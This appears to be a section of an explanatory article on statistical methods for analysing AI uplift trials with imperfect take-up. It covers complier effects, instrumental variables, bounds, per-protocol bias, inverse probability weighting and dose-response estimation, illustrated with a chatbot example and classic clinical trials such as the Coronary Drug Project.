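In the bottom row, the trial provides almost no information about the effect of use. Even these margins become unreliable when the difference in take-up is small and uncertain, because the calculation divides by that difference, which could be close to zero. Economists call this the problem of *weak instruments*.

### Assumptions that are easier to defend

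The ratio equals the complier effect only under five assumptions. Kédagni, Wu and Cui (2024) observe in *Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance* that such assumptions are often questionable in practice, and that this leads some researchers to doubt that the ratio has any causal meaning. Some of the five assumptions are plausible in uplift trials.

Random assignment is part of the trial design. In the biology trial, an independent statistician assigned participants using a public source of random numbers. Missing results can still bias the comparison if one arm loses more of its discouraged participants than the other. Losses were almost equal in this trial, with 12 people in the internet arm and 13 in the AI arm leaving early or missing too many sessions.

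Assignment must also change use, or there are no compliers to study. Researchers can check this directly by comparing take-up in the two arms.

The third assumption is that there are no defiers. Imbens considers it plausible when assignment works as an incentive, because few people respond to an incentive by doing the opposite. It is less plausible when assignment means facing one decision-maker rather than another. In an example from Imbens and Angrist, two officials screen applicants for a social programme, and the one who is more lenient overall may still reject some applicants whom the other would accept.

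With defiers present, the ratio becomes:

(share of compliers × complier effect − share of defiers × defier effect) ÷ (share of compliers − share of defiers)

Suppose 55% of people in the parking trial are compliers and 5% are defiers, which still gives a 50-point difference in take-up. If both groups gain 20 points from the chatbot, the ratio is still 20. If defiers gain 60 points instead, it falls to 16. A few defiers therefore change the ratio little unless AI affects them very differently from compliers, and the economist de Chaisemartin shows that a substantially weaker condition can replace the assumption that there are no defiers.

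Defiers would use AI only if they were not offered it, so nobody can be a defier in a trial that completely blocks AI in the internet arm. The biology trial's blocking was imperfect, but only two of the 77 people in the AI arm never used the models, so defiers can have been only a tiny share of participants.

### When the offer changes more than use

The exclusion restriction is the assumption that assignment affects results only by changing AI use. Imbens calls it the most critical and typically the most controversial assumption. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2023) stresses that randomisation does not guarantee it. In the draft lottery, a man with a low number who was fit but unwilling to serve might have stayed in education or left the country, and either choice could have changed his later earnings even though he never served. In *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, Jones (2015)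 argues that such side effects are likely among always-users and never-users in some common situations.

An uplift trial could have this problem if people in the AI arm search the web less without ever prompting a model. Perhaps they put off their research because they plan to ask the chatbot later, and then run out of time. Suppose this lowers the success rate of the AI arm's 40 never-users from 10% to 5%. They win 2 appeals instead of 4, the AI arm wins 20 in total, and the ratio falls to (20 − 12) ÷ 50, or 16 points. The general rule for a side effect on never-users is:

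ratio = complier effect + side effect × (share of never-users ÷ share of compliers)

Here that is 20 − 5 × (0.4 ÷ 0.5) = 16. A given side effect distorts the ratio more when there are fewer compliers.

People who search less because they are asking the chatbot instead do not violate the assumption, since their reduced searching is part of the effect of using AI. This probably explains most of the drop in searching in the biology trial, where nearly everyone in the AI arm used the models.

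Demoralisation in the internet arm is harder to deal with. Never-users have little reason to mind missing a chatbot they would have ignored, so the discouraged participants are likely to be compliers. If discouragement lowers the success rate of the internet arm's 50 compliers from 10% to 8%, participants in that arm win 11 appeals instead of 12, and the ratio rises by two points to 22. Those two points come from low morale and would not exist among people who had never heard of the trial.

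Participants in Hong and colleagues' study rated their effort and frustration throughout, and their ratings were similar in the two arms. Between weeks 2 and 8, people in the internet arm became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, so they may have felt that they were missing something. But they did not report trying less hard, and they were no more likely than people in the AI arm to leave the study or miss sessions. This makes serious demoralisation unlikely, though self-reports are an imperfect measure of effort.

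The definition of use can also break the exclusion restriction. *Accounting for Dropouts in Evaluations of Social Programs* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1998) found that the assumption behind the standard no-show correction typically fails when people receive part of a programme before dropping out. Suppose everyone in the AI arm of an uncontaminated parking trial opens the chatbot. Sixty people use it throughout and win 30% of their appeals, while 40 ask one question and win 15%. The AI arm wins 24 appeals and the internet arm 10.

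If researchers count only the 60 as users, the ratio is 14 ÷ 0.6, or about 23 points, which overstates the 20-point benefit of using the chatbot throughout because it credits the 60 with the other 40's gains. If researchers count everyone as a user, the ratio is 14 points, a correct average of the gains from thorough and brief use. A strict definition of use therefore does not isolate the effect of serious use. Simulations by Papazoglou and colleagues suggest the same difficulty, since the ratio was always unbiased when patients either took a treatment or did not, but not when they could take part of it.

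### Participants who share answers

The last assumption is *no interference*, meaning that one participant's assignment and use do not affect another participant's result. Someone in the AI arm could violate it by passing a good letter to a friend in the trial.

Suppose 10 compliers in the internet arm copy letters that a chatbot wrote for friends in the AI arm, and win 3 appeals instead of 1. The internet arm now wins 14 appeals. If researchers record the copiers as non-users, the ratio falls from 20 points to (22 − 14) ÷ 50, or 16 points. By contrast, if 10 never-users in the AI arm copy letters from their neighbours in that arm and win 3 appeals instead of 1, the ratio rises to 24 points.

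Researchers could ask participants about second-hand use and count it as use, but this would not fully solve the problem, because when people share, the effect of giving one person a chatbot depends on how many others have one. Imbens describes a job-training experiment in which researchers varied the programme's scale between labour markets and found that scale substantially changed the average effect. Similarly, a trial that gives half of a close-knit group access to AI might not predict what happens when everyone has it.

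Hong and colleagues kept the arms in separate rooms, blocked email and messaging apps, and let participants read online forums but not post in them. These measures made sharing during sessions difficult, but they could not stop friends from talking afterward.

### Is the complier effect worth knowing?

Critics object that compliers are a strange group to study, even if all five assumptions hold. Imbens quotes two such critics. The economist Angus Deaton wrote, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE." Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causality, asked whether researchers study compliers because they are interested in them or because the effect on compliers is the one they can estimate mathematically.

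Part of the objection is that nobody can identify the compliers. On a panel at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, the statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen raised this problem about another principal stratum, people who would catch HIV with or without a vaccine: "You have no idea who those individuals are." A doctor deciding whom to vaccinate cannot pick them out. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that when a stratum is small, it may be unclear how to use the effect in that stratum to make decisions. In the flu experiment, compliers were only about 12% of patients.

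Who the compliers are also depends on the offer. *Causal inference via implied interventions* (2025) notes that different instruments can produce different groups of compliers, each with its own effect. A login alone might attract only chatbot enthusiasts, while a login with daily reminders might also attract sceptics. Two trials of the same model could therefore find different complier effects and both be right.

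Imbens replies that the complier effect is a second-best answer. Suppose a medical trial enrolled only men, although the researchers wanted to know about everyone. They should still report the result for men and acknowledge the limitation. Imbens concedes that compliers are a slightly worse case, because researchers can tell who is a man but not who is a complier.

The objection that researchers cannot identify the compliers is weaker in many uplift trials. If the internet arm has no access to AI, there are no always-users, and everyone who uses AI in the AI arm is a complier, so researchers can interview them and read their chat logs. Tchetgen Tchetgen likewise considered compliers less problematic when the comparison arm cannot get the treatment, but that view relied partly on double blinding, which an uplift trial cannot have.

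Even with contamination, researchers can describe compliers as a group using the same subtraction that gives their success rates. If 36 of the AI arm's 60 users and 8 of the internet arm's 10 users are under 30, then 36 − 8 = 28 of the 60 − 10 = 50 compliers, or 56%, are under 30. Readers can use such figures to judge how closely compliers resemble the people a policy concerns.

The complier effect can also help when take-up outside the trial will differ from take-up within it, and *Non-compliance and missing data in health economic evaluation* (2019) recommends using it this way. If 80% of people would use the parking chatbot after its release and nobody would use it otherwise, offering it should raise success by about 0.8 × 20 = 16 points. This prediction assumes that the extra users would gain as much as the trial's compliers did, which the trial cannot show.

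### Bounds on the effect for everyone

Critics who want the effect of use on the whole population can calculate *bounds* on it, the smallest and largest values consistent with the data. The econometrician Charles Manski, and later Alexander Balke and Pearl, developed methods for doing this. The data don't show how always-users would do without AI or how never-users would do with it. But these missing success rates must lie between 0% and 100%, which limits how small or large the effect could be.

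For the parking trial, the bounds use the following information:

| Type | Share | Success with AI | Success without AI | Possible effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Always-user | 10% | 30% | Unknown | −70 to 30 points |
| Never-user | 40% | Unknown | 10% | −10 to 90 points |

Weighting the lowest possible effects by each type's share gives 10 − 7 − 4 = −1 point, and weighting the highest gives 10 + 3 + 36 = 49 points. Averaged over everyone, using the chatbot could therefore do anything from lowering success by 1 point to raising it by 49. This range is 50 points wide, which equals the percentage of people who are not compliers. More participants would not narrow it, because the missing information is how well people would have done in situations they never faced.

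Further assumptions can narrow the range. If the chatbot never makes anyone less likely to succeed, the effects for always-users and never-users can't be below zero, and the lower bound rises to 10 points, the same as the intention-to-treat effect. This assumption may be reasonable for a parking appeal, but less so for laboratory work, where a confident wrong answer could waste days.

The flu experiment had few compliers, so the bounds on the vaccine's effect are wide, running from a 24-point reduction in hospital visits to a 64-point increase. Imbens considers bounds a principled approach but objects to reporting them alone. Two trials could have the same bounds even if one shows a clear benefit for compliers and the other shows no benefit for anyone, so Imbens would also report the complier effect.

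The same data can also show that an assumption is false. In the flu experiment, the subtraction method gives vaccinated compliers a rate of hospital visits slightly below zero, which is impossible. Imbens notes that the discrepancy is small enough to be due to chance. A large discrepancy would mean that the exclusion restriction or the no-defiers assumption was false, perhaps because the letters prompted physicians to give other advice about avoiding flu.

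In the biology trial, the 92-point difference in take-up leaves a range only about 8 points wide. Chance is a bigger source of uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect of access on completing the core tasks spans about 17 points, from −9.9 to 6.9.

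## Why comparing heavy users with everyone else misleads

Researchers who have participants' chat logs may be tempted to check whether the people who used the AI most also did best. There are three common ways to do this:

- A **per-protocol comparison** drops the people who departed from the study plan and compares what remains of the two arms. Dropping only those who never opened the chatbot, which some trials call "modified intention to treat", is a comparison of this kind.
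- An **as-treated comparison** ignores assignment and compares people who used AI with people who did not, whichever arm they were in.
- A **within-arm comparison** looks only at the AI arm and relates intensity of use to success.

Hong and colleagues' biology trial includes a per-protocol set and an analysis of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Murray, Swanson and Hernán (2019) warn in *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* that per-protocol and as-treated comparisons generally give biased estimates of the effect of treatment unless people depart from the plan at random. Within-arm comparisons have the same problem, because in all three kinds of comparison participants have partly sorted themselves into the groups.

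### How a useless chatbot can look helpful

Suppose the chatbot in the parking trial does nothing for anyone. Each arm has 50 diligent people, who win 60% of their appeals, and 50 casual people, who win 20%. Each arm therefore wins 30 + 10 = 40 appeals. The plan asks people in the AI arm to send at least ten prompts, and diligent people are more likely to do as the plan asks:

| Prompts sent | Diligent people | Casual people | Appeals won | Success rate |
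|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more | 30 | 10 | 18 + 2 = 20 | 50% |
| One to nine | 10 | 10 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 40% |
| None | 10 | 30 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 30% |

Success rises steadily with use, although no prompt helped anyone. If nobody in the internet arm uses AI, the different comparisons give these results:

| Comparison | Heavy users or AI arm | Compared with | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| By assignment | Whole AI arm, 40% | Whole internet arm, 40% | 0 points |
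| Per-protocol | Heavy users, 50% | Whole internet arm, 40% | 10 points |
| As-treated | Heavy users, 50% | Everyone else in both arms, 37.5% | 12.5 points |
| Within-arm | Heavy users, 50% | People in the AI arm who sent no prompts, 30% | 20 points |

Only the comparison by assignment is right. The errors in the others follow a simple rule:

apparent effect = difference in the share of diligent people × difference in success between diligent and casual people

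Of the heavy users, 75% are diligent, compared with 50% of the internet arm, so the per-protocol comparison gives 0.25 × 40 = 10 points. The within-arm comparison is the least accurate because only 25% of the people who sent no prompts are diligent, which gives 0.5 × 40 = 20 points.

Diligence is a *confounder* here, meaning it causes both use and success. A bigger trial would make the mistake more convincing, because with ten times as many people, the 20-point gap would be nearly six standard errors from zero.

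### How a useful chatbot can look useless

Now suppose the chatbot adds 20 percentage points to the success rate of anyone who sends ten or more prompts and does nothing for anyone else. This time, half of each arm have strong cases, which they win 60% of the time without help, and half have weak cases, which they win 20% of the time without help.

In the AI arm, people with strong cases tend to finish quickly, and only 10 of the 50 send ten prompts. The 50 people with weak cases get stuck and keep asking, so 40 of them send ten. These 50 heavy users win 8 strong cases and 16 weak ones, or 24 of 50 (48%). The other 50 people in the arm win 24 strong cases and 2 weak ones, or 26 of 50 (52%). The heavy users do 4 points worse than the others, even though the chatbot raised the heavy users' success rate by 20 points.

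The true gain is 20 points, but the as-treated comparison gives only 4 and the per-protocol comparison only 8. Comparing the arms by assignment gives a difference of 10 points (50% against 40%), and dividing that by the share of people who were heavy users (50%) gives the correct 20 points.

Doctors create the same pattern when they give a new treatment mainly to their sickest patients. In Murray and colleagues' example, people on the new treatment are sicker on average than people on usual care, so the treatment looks worse than it is.

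In a real uplift trial, some people probably prompt a lot because they are diligent and others because they are stuck. Diligence makes heavy use look more helpful than it is, while being stuck makes it look less helpful, and the chat logs alone don't show which bias is larger. A positive relationship between prompts and success could therefore overstate or understate the benefit of heavy use, and finding no relationship doesn't show that heavy use is useless.

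### The Coronary Drug Project

The classic demonstration comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs. It randomly assigned 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack to a placebo or one of five active treatments, including clofibrate, which lowers blood fats. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) reports that 20.0% of the men assigned to clofibrate died within five years, against 20.9% of those assigned to placebo. But about a third of the men in each of these two arms took less than 80% of their medication, so perhaps the drug worked for those who took it properly.

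In 1980 the project's researchers published death rates by adherence, meaning how closely the men kept to their prescribed doses. Curt Furberg of Wake Forest University gives the figures in the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* (2009):

| | Took at least 80% of doses | Took less than 80% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% died | 24.6% died | 9.6 points |
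| Placebo | 15.1% died | 28.2% died | 13.1 points |

The gap in survival between men who took their pills and men who didn't was even larger in the placebo group than in the clofibrate group, so the clofibrate row alone is not good evidence for the drug. Because a placebo has no active ingredient, the men who took their pills must have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival. They may have had healthier habits, or some of the others may have stopped taking their pills because they were ill. Adjusting for 40 characteristics measured at the start of the trial barely changed the gap.

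The Aspirin Myocardial Infarction Study later found the same pattern. Among participants who took their pills reliably, 6.1% died on aspirin and 5.1% on placebo. About 22% of the other participants died in each arm. Furberg also cites a meta-analysis in which good adherence to a placebo was associated with 44% lower odds of death, almost the same as the 45% for good adherence to drugs.

In the Coronary Drug Project, 15.0% of the men who reliably took clofibrate died, compared with 15.1% of those who reliably took the placebo. This per-protocol comparison correctly suggests that clofibrate did little. It worked because the reliable pill-takers in the two arms were much the same kind of men. An uplift trial has no placebo chatbot to show which people in its internet arm would have been heavy users. Comparing heavy users with that whole arm is like comparing the reliable clofibrate-takers with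 all the placebo men in the adherence analysis, 19.4% of whom died. Clofibrate would then seem to prevent more than four deaths per 100 men.

Even a placebo does not guarantee a fair comparison. The project's high-dose estrogen arm had twice as many poor adherers as the placebo arm, perhaps because of the drug's serious side effects, so the men who kept taking it may have been unusual.

### The effect of following the plan

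A per-protocol *comparison* is a calculation. The per-protocol *effect* is an estimand, and a good one for someone who intends to use a treatment properly:

per-protocol effect = average Y if everyone followed the AI arm's plan − average Y if everyone followed the internet arm's plan

This effect concerns everyone in the trial, not only the compliers, and it can differ a lot from the intention-to-treat effect. Murray and colleagues describe a trial of hormone therapy in which only about 60% of women were still taking their assigned pills after six years. Assignment to the therapy raised the rate of breast cancer by an estimated 25%, while taking it continuously raised it by an estimated 68%. The eight-year risk rose by 0.83 percentage points with assignment and by 1.44 percentage points with continuous use.

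*Per-Protocol Analyses of Pragmatic Trials* (Hernán and Robins, 2017) argues for estimating the per-protocol effect. Hernán recommends it as one of several articles that explain why per-protocol effects are necessary and why naive per-protocol analyses are dangerous. Epidemiologists call an analysis naive if it drops people without adjusting for the reasons they departed from the plan.

The effect is hard to interpret until researchers define what counts as following the plan. In a trial of the heart drug candesartan, the protocol told patients to stop taking the drug if they developed kidney problems or low blood pressure, so patients who stopped for these reasons were still following the plan. Similarly, an uplift trial's plan might be to consult the AI every week until the task is complete. Someone who finishes in week five and never logs in again has followed that plan. A rule based on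 total prompts could misclassify that person as a light user, and it would misclassify the fastest participants most often.

### Adjusting for the causes of weekly AI use

The adjustment that Hernán and Robins favour belongs to a family of techniques called *g-methods*, which Robins began developing in the 1980s. The simplest to carry out is *inverse probability weighting*. Young, Vatsa and colleagues (2019), in *Interval-cohort designs and bias in the estimation of per-protocol effects*, describe a version for monthly treatment. In an eight-week uplift trial, it would work like this:

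1. Write a weekly rule for each arm, such as "use the AI on the task every week until it is complete" and "use no AI".
2. Each week, record whether people kept to the rule. Also record anything that might affect both their use of AI and their eventual success, such as their progress so far.
3. Follow each person until the first week in which they break the rule, and ignore what happens to them afterwards. Statisticians call this *censoring*.
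4. Estimate the probability that a person with a given history would keep to the rule in each week.
5. Multiply these weekly probabilities together and give each remaining person a weight of 1 divided by the product.
6. Compare the weighted results in the two arms.

The weights let the people who remain stand in for similar people who left. Suppose that at the start of week two, 50 people in the AI arm are on track and 50 are stuck. As before, the chatbot doesn't help, so 60% of those on track and 20% of those stuck eventually succeed, whatever they use. 80% of those on track keep using the AI, compared with 40% of those stuck.

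| | On track | Stuck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of week two | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Still following the rule | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Successes among those still following it | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Weight | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 | |
| Weighted number of people | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Weighted successes | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Without weights, the AI arm's success rate is 28 ÷ 60, or 47%. With them, it is 40%, the same as in an internet arm with the same mix of people. If someone who was stuck in week two is on track and still using the AI in week three, their weight becomes 1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.8), or about 3.1.

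If the chatbot worked, an ordinary regression that controls for progress could not replace weighting. Progress in week three influences whether people keep using the AI, so leaving it out creates confounding. But that progress is also partly a result of using the AI in week two, so holding it constant would remove some of the benefit researchers want to measure. Murray and colleagues call this treatment-confounder feedback. Weighting avoids this problem because it uses progress to calculate the weights but doesn't hold it constant when comparing results.

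### What the adjustment requires

The method depends mainly on researchers having measured every important shared cause of use and success. No statistical test can confirm that they have. If the trial records progress but not diligence, and diligence affects both use and success in ways that progress doesn't capture, the weighted comparison remains biased.

It would therefore help to measure people's prior skill, motivation and expectations of AI, then record their progress and frustration each week. *Examining the Dose-Response Effects of Mindfulness Meditation Interventions on Well-Being*, the protocol for a meditation trial, lists conscientiousness, openness to experience, depressive symptoms and motivation among the variables to adjust for. Conscientiousness is close to the diligence in the parking example. Researchers also need to time the weekly measurements so they can tell whether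 someone was stuck *before* deciding to open the chatbot.

Participants whose usage logs are missing may still have used the AI. The original Coronary Drug Project analysis counted men with missing adherence records as poor adherers, although missing records predicted death. In Murray and colleagues' figures for the placebo arm, the unadjusted mortality gap is 14.3 points when missing records are counted this way and 11.0 when they are treated more carefully.

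Weighting also fails when people with some histories are certain to depart from the plan, as Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2024) explain in *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*. If everyone who gets stuck abandons the chatbot, we cannot use weighting to estimate how they would have done had they continued. In a small trial this can happen by chance. Even if someone remains, that one person can have a very large weight and dominate the result. The method also needs a correct statistical model of who keeps to the plan.

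Murray and colleagues suggest checking for leftover confounding with a *negative control*, an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. An uplift trial could have everyone take a short quiz, without AI, on an unrelated subject. If the people who followed the AI plan still scored better after weighting, the weighting probably missed some difference between them and the others.

### Does the adjustment work?

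The placebo arm of the Coronary Drug Project is a good test, because taking a placebo reliably should not in itself prevent deaths. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, reanalysed data on the arm's 2,787 men. They used 39 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, most of which were updated at visits every four months. The raw difference in five-year mortality between consistently good and consistently poor adherers was 9.6 percentage points. Adjusting for the starting characteristics reduced it to 1.5 points, and weighting for later changes reduced it to 0.01.

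This is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval around the final estimate ran from about −12 to 13 points, and even the raw difference in this analysis was compatible with zero. Other versions of the model gave adjusted differences between −0.7 and 4.5 points. In the same researchers' more precise 2016 reanalysis, adjustment reduced the gap from 10.9 points to 2.5, with an interval from −2.1 to 7.0. So adjustment seems to remove most of the gap, but we can't tell from these data whether it removes all of it.

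Simulations can test the method more rigorously because the researchers set the true effect. Young and colleagues simulated a five-year drug trial with 100,000 people per arm, in which the treatment had no effect and about 40% of each arm departed from the plan. With strong confounding, the naive per-protocol comparison made deaths look 77% more common in one arm than the other. Weighting with complete monthly data correctly showed no difference.

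When the simulated researchers measured people only once a year, the weighted analysis wrongly showed a 19% difference under strong confounding and a 3% difference under weak confounding, because the weights could not account for changes in people's circumstances between visits. A questionnaire at the end of an eight-week uplift trial would have a similar weakness, since it would capture little about why someone stopped using the AI in week three.

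Xuan and colleagues also found in simulations that weighting beat the naive comparison in most scenarios, even when the adjustment was imperfect. The exception was an unusual case in which the biases from two confounders cancelled out in the naive comparison. A trial with both diligent and stuck heavy users might be such a case, but researchers couldn't know whether the biases cancelled exactly.

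### Per-protocol comparisons against instrumental variables

Another option is to use assignment as an instrumental variable, which gives the complier effect. Papazoglou and colleagues tested this method against the naive per-protocol comparison in a 2025 simulation study. They based it on a trial in pregnant women with sleep apnoea, which tested CPAP, a machine that blows air to keep a sleeper's airway open. Each simulated trial had 350 patients, and the treatment lowered average blood pressure by 5 mmHg. They varied who departed from the plan and by how much across 368 scenarios, and ran each scenario 500 times.

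The table below shows average estimates in mmHg. In every scenario, some patients departed from the plan at random. In all but the top row, others departed from it because of what their blood pressure would have been without treatment.

| Use of the machine | Who departs from the plan | True complier effect | Per-protocol | Instrumental variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Random patients only | −5.01 | −5.00 | −5.01 |
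| All or nothing | Low-pressure patients never use it | −5.51 | −4.95 | −5.52 |
| All or nothing | Low-pressure patients always use it | −5.51 | −5.51 | −5.51 |
| Partial use possible | Low-pressure patients never use it | −5.00 | −4.73 | −5.55 |
| Partial use possible | Low-pressure patients always use it | −5.00 | −5.51 | −5.53 |
| Partial use possible | Low-pressure patients never use it, high-pressure patients always do | −4.99 | −4.30 | −5.12 |

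When patients used the machine either fully or not at all, the instrumental-variable estimate was accurate except for a slight error when about 85% of patients were not compliers. The per-protocol comparison was wrong whenever blood pressure determined who never used the machine. In the second row, its 95% confidence interval excluded the true complier effect in essentially every run.

When departures were random, the per-protocol comparison was more accurate than the instrumental variable estimate, with a mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) of 0.008 compared with 0.022. But researchers rarely have reason to believe that people ignore an AI at random.

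When nobody could get the machine without being assigned to it, the per-protocol comparison always recovered the average effect on *all* patients, though it missed the effect on compliers. This is less reassuring than it looks, because Papazoglou and colleagues simulated each patient's blood pressure with treatment separately from the same patient's pressure without it. Patients who would have done well untreated therefore did no better than others when treated. In an uplift trial, diligent people would probably do better both with AI and without it.

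The result would change if the machine instead lowered every patient's pressure by exactly 5. Suppose low-pressure patients never used it. The remaining treated patients would start with above-average pressure and end at about 69.5 instead of 69. The whole control arm would average 74, so the per-protocol comparison would give about −4.5, which is wrong for compliers and everyone else. The accurate result in the table's third row depends on the same feature of the simulation.

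When patients could use the machine for part of the night, the per-protocol and instrumental-variable estimates were both biased unless patients departed from their assignment at random. The per-protocol estimate was closer to the truth when patients with low blood pressure never used the machine. The instrumental-variable estimate was closer when patients with low and high blood pressure departed in opposite directions. In two scenarios of this second type, blood pressure sometimes determined use almost completely, which made assignment a weak instrument, and the instrumental-variable estimates were very far off in about 2.5% of those runs.

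Even when patients departed from the plan at random, the per-protocol estimate depended on the definition of use. The estimate was correct, at −5.0, when only patients who used the machine all night counted as following the plan. It was −4.4 when using it for at least half the night counted, and −4.0 when any use counted, because these looser definitions included people who had received only part of the treatment.

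## When use is a matter of amount and skill

Use of a breathing machine can be measured in hours, but use of a chatbot has no obvious unit. In an uplift trial, one participant might ask it a single question, another might consult it on every task, and a third might hand the whole job to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps with little supervision. Researchers have to turn what participants did into a number before they can estimate the effect of use, and any number they choose leaves out part of the behaviour.

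### What counts as use

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| At least one prompt | The difference between one idle question and weeks of reliance |
| Share of tasks on which the person used AI | How much the AI contributed to each task, and whether the person used it on the hard ones |
| Number of prompts | How good the prompts were, since a skilled user may need fewer |
| Tokens | Whether anyone read them, since pasting in a long document raises the count |
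| Hours | Whether the person was working or had just left the window open |
| Acting on the advice | Whether the advice was any good, and the benefit of rejecting bad advice |
| Handing a whole task to an agent | How much the person contributed after the first instruction |

In the biology trial, people in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and Hong and colleagues also recorded tokens and image uploads. The average doesn't show how much use varied between people, because it would be 23 whether everyone sent 23 prompts a day or half the arm sent 44 and the other half sent 2.

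The AI arm also requested its first laboratory materials sooner than the internet arm, but its requests were correct about as often. The models frequently gave wrong answers on this part of the work, and a participant who follows a wrong answer is using the AI as much as one who follows a right answer.

The kind of use matters too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, and then tested them without AI. Access to AI raised their scores. A week later, the gains remained for students who had used the AI as a tutor but had faded for those who had it write for them. If the students chose how to use the AI, part of this contrast may reflect differences between the students. Still, an hour spent asking for explanations probably has a different effect than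 an hour spent asking for finished text.

Measures of the amount of use disagree most when the AI is an agent. Someone who gives an agent one instruction and later collects the finished work has sent one prompt and spent two minutes, while the agent may have used millions of tokens. That person could be almost the lightest user in the trial by number of prompts and the heaviest by tokens. The result also reflects what the AI can do alone more than how well it helps a person, so it is important to compare it with the AI-only condition that Vaccaro and colleagues propose.

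*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends activity logs, browser extensions and screen recordings for measuring use, along with counts of queries, revisions, and active and idle time. Researchers can collect several of these measures, but they should choose the one for their main analysis of use before they see the results, because different measures can give very different estimates.

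### How a threshold inflates the complier effect

The simplest way to handle uneven use is to set a threshold and count only the people above it as users. In the parking trial, this gave an estimate of 23 points when the true benefit of thorough use was 20, and the error can be much larger.

Suppose nobody in the internet arm uses AI. In the AI arm, 40% of people use it heavily and gain 20 percentage points, 50% use it lightly and gain 10, and 10% never use it. The intention-to-treat effect is:

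0.4 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 13 points

Researchers then divide by take-up to get the complier effect, but take-up depends on where they draw the line:

| Who counts as a user | Take-up | 13 ÷ take-up | True average gain of these users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who used the AI | 90% | 14.4 points | 14.4 points |
| Heavy users | 40% | 32.5 points | 20 points |
| The keenest quarter of the heavy users | 10% | 130 points | 20 points |

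No group gained 32.5 points, and a success rate cannot rise by 130. The mistake is that the light users' gains still count towards the 13 points, while the light users themselves no longer count towards take-up. For the heavy-user line:

ratio = heavy users' gain + light users' gain × (share of light users ÷ share of heavy users)

This gives 20 + 10 × (0.5 ÷ 0.4) = 32.5. The stricter the line, the larger the overestimate.

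Marshall (2016), in *Coarsening Bias*, calls the error a violation of the exclusion restriction, because the offer improves light users' results without changing their recorded status as non-users. In Marshall's example, from a study of schooling and voting in Britain, replacing years of schooling with a yes-or-no measure of finishing high school made the estimated effect on voting Conservative three times too large.

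The 2026 guidelines risk the same mistake when they suggest defining compliance as using the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks. If the heavy users in the example used it for nine tasks in ten and the light users for five in ten, only the heavy users would count as compliers, and the estimate would be 32.5 points. The 80% figure is an example, and the same guideline tells researchers to track partial compliance continuously, which would give them the data to avoid the error. But it also recommends calculating the complier effect and does not warn that a threshold can inflate the estimate.

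A threshold does no harm if use below it has no effect, or if the offer does not lead anyone to use the AI in amounts below it. Andresen and Huber (2021), in *Instrument-based estimation with binarised treatments*, also require that the offer does not change how much people use a treatment if they would be above the threshold anyway. The ratio then gives the average effect on the people whom the offer moves above the threshold, including the effect of any further use. In the example, that effect is 20 points.

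They also propose recalculating the difference in take-up at every possible line to check that it never falls before the chosen line or rises after it. In a trial with no contamination, this difference is the share of the AI arm at or above each line, which can only stay level or fall as the line gets stricter. Any line that excludes some light users therefore fails the check.

Moving the line between use and non-use also changes who the compliers are, as *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2020) points out. Estimates based on different lines therefore apply to different groups of people.

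Counting any amount of AI use as use avoids the inflated estimate if no one in the internet arm used AI, but the resulting estimate of 14.4 points combines people who barely used the AI with people who relied on it.

### The average causal response

Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, extend the complier effect to treatments that come in amounts, such as drug doses, cigarettes or years of schooling. They divide the effect of assignment by the difference in the average *amount* of use:

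average causal response = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (average amount in the AI arm − average amount in the internet arm)

Suppose the light users in the example spent one hour with the AI and the heavy users spent four. The AI arm then averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.1 hours, and the internet arm averages zero. The average causal response is 13 ÷ 2.1, or about 6.2 points per hour. The denominator, 2.1 hours, is no longer a compliance rate, as *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects* (2016) warns.

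The 6.2 points are a weighted average of the gains from successive hours. Each hour's weight is proportional to the number of people who reach that hour because of the offer. Suppose the first hour adds 10 points for everyone who spends it, and the next three add another 10 between them:

| Hour of use | People per 100 who reach it because of the offer | Weight | Gain from that hour |
|---|---|---|---|
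| First | 90 | 43% | 10 points |
| Second | 40 | 19% | 3.3 points |
| Third | 40 | 19% | 3.3 points |
| Fourth | 40 | 19% | 3.3 points |

Heavy users are 44% of the people who used the AI, but they get 76% of the weight in this average because they account for 160 of the 210 hours. Andresen and Huber object that the same person can belong to several of the groups in the average, which makes it harder to interpret. Angrist and Imbens acknowledge this overlap but expect it to be small in their main example. Their instrument is the time of year in which American men were born, which would typically add no more than one year of schooling. The overlap could be much larger in an uplift trial, because giving people a chatbot may increase their use from nothing to hundreds of prompts.

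*Bridging Methodologies* (2024) explains that the calculation does not assume every hour is equally useful. But multiplying 6.2 by ten hours to predict a gain of 62 points is valid only if they are. In the example, the hours after the first are worth only about half the average.

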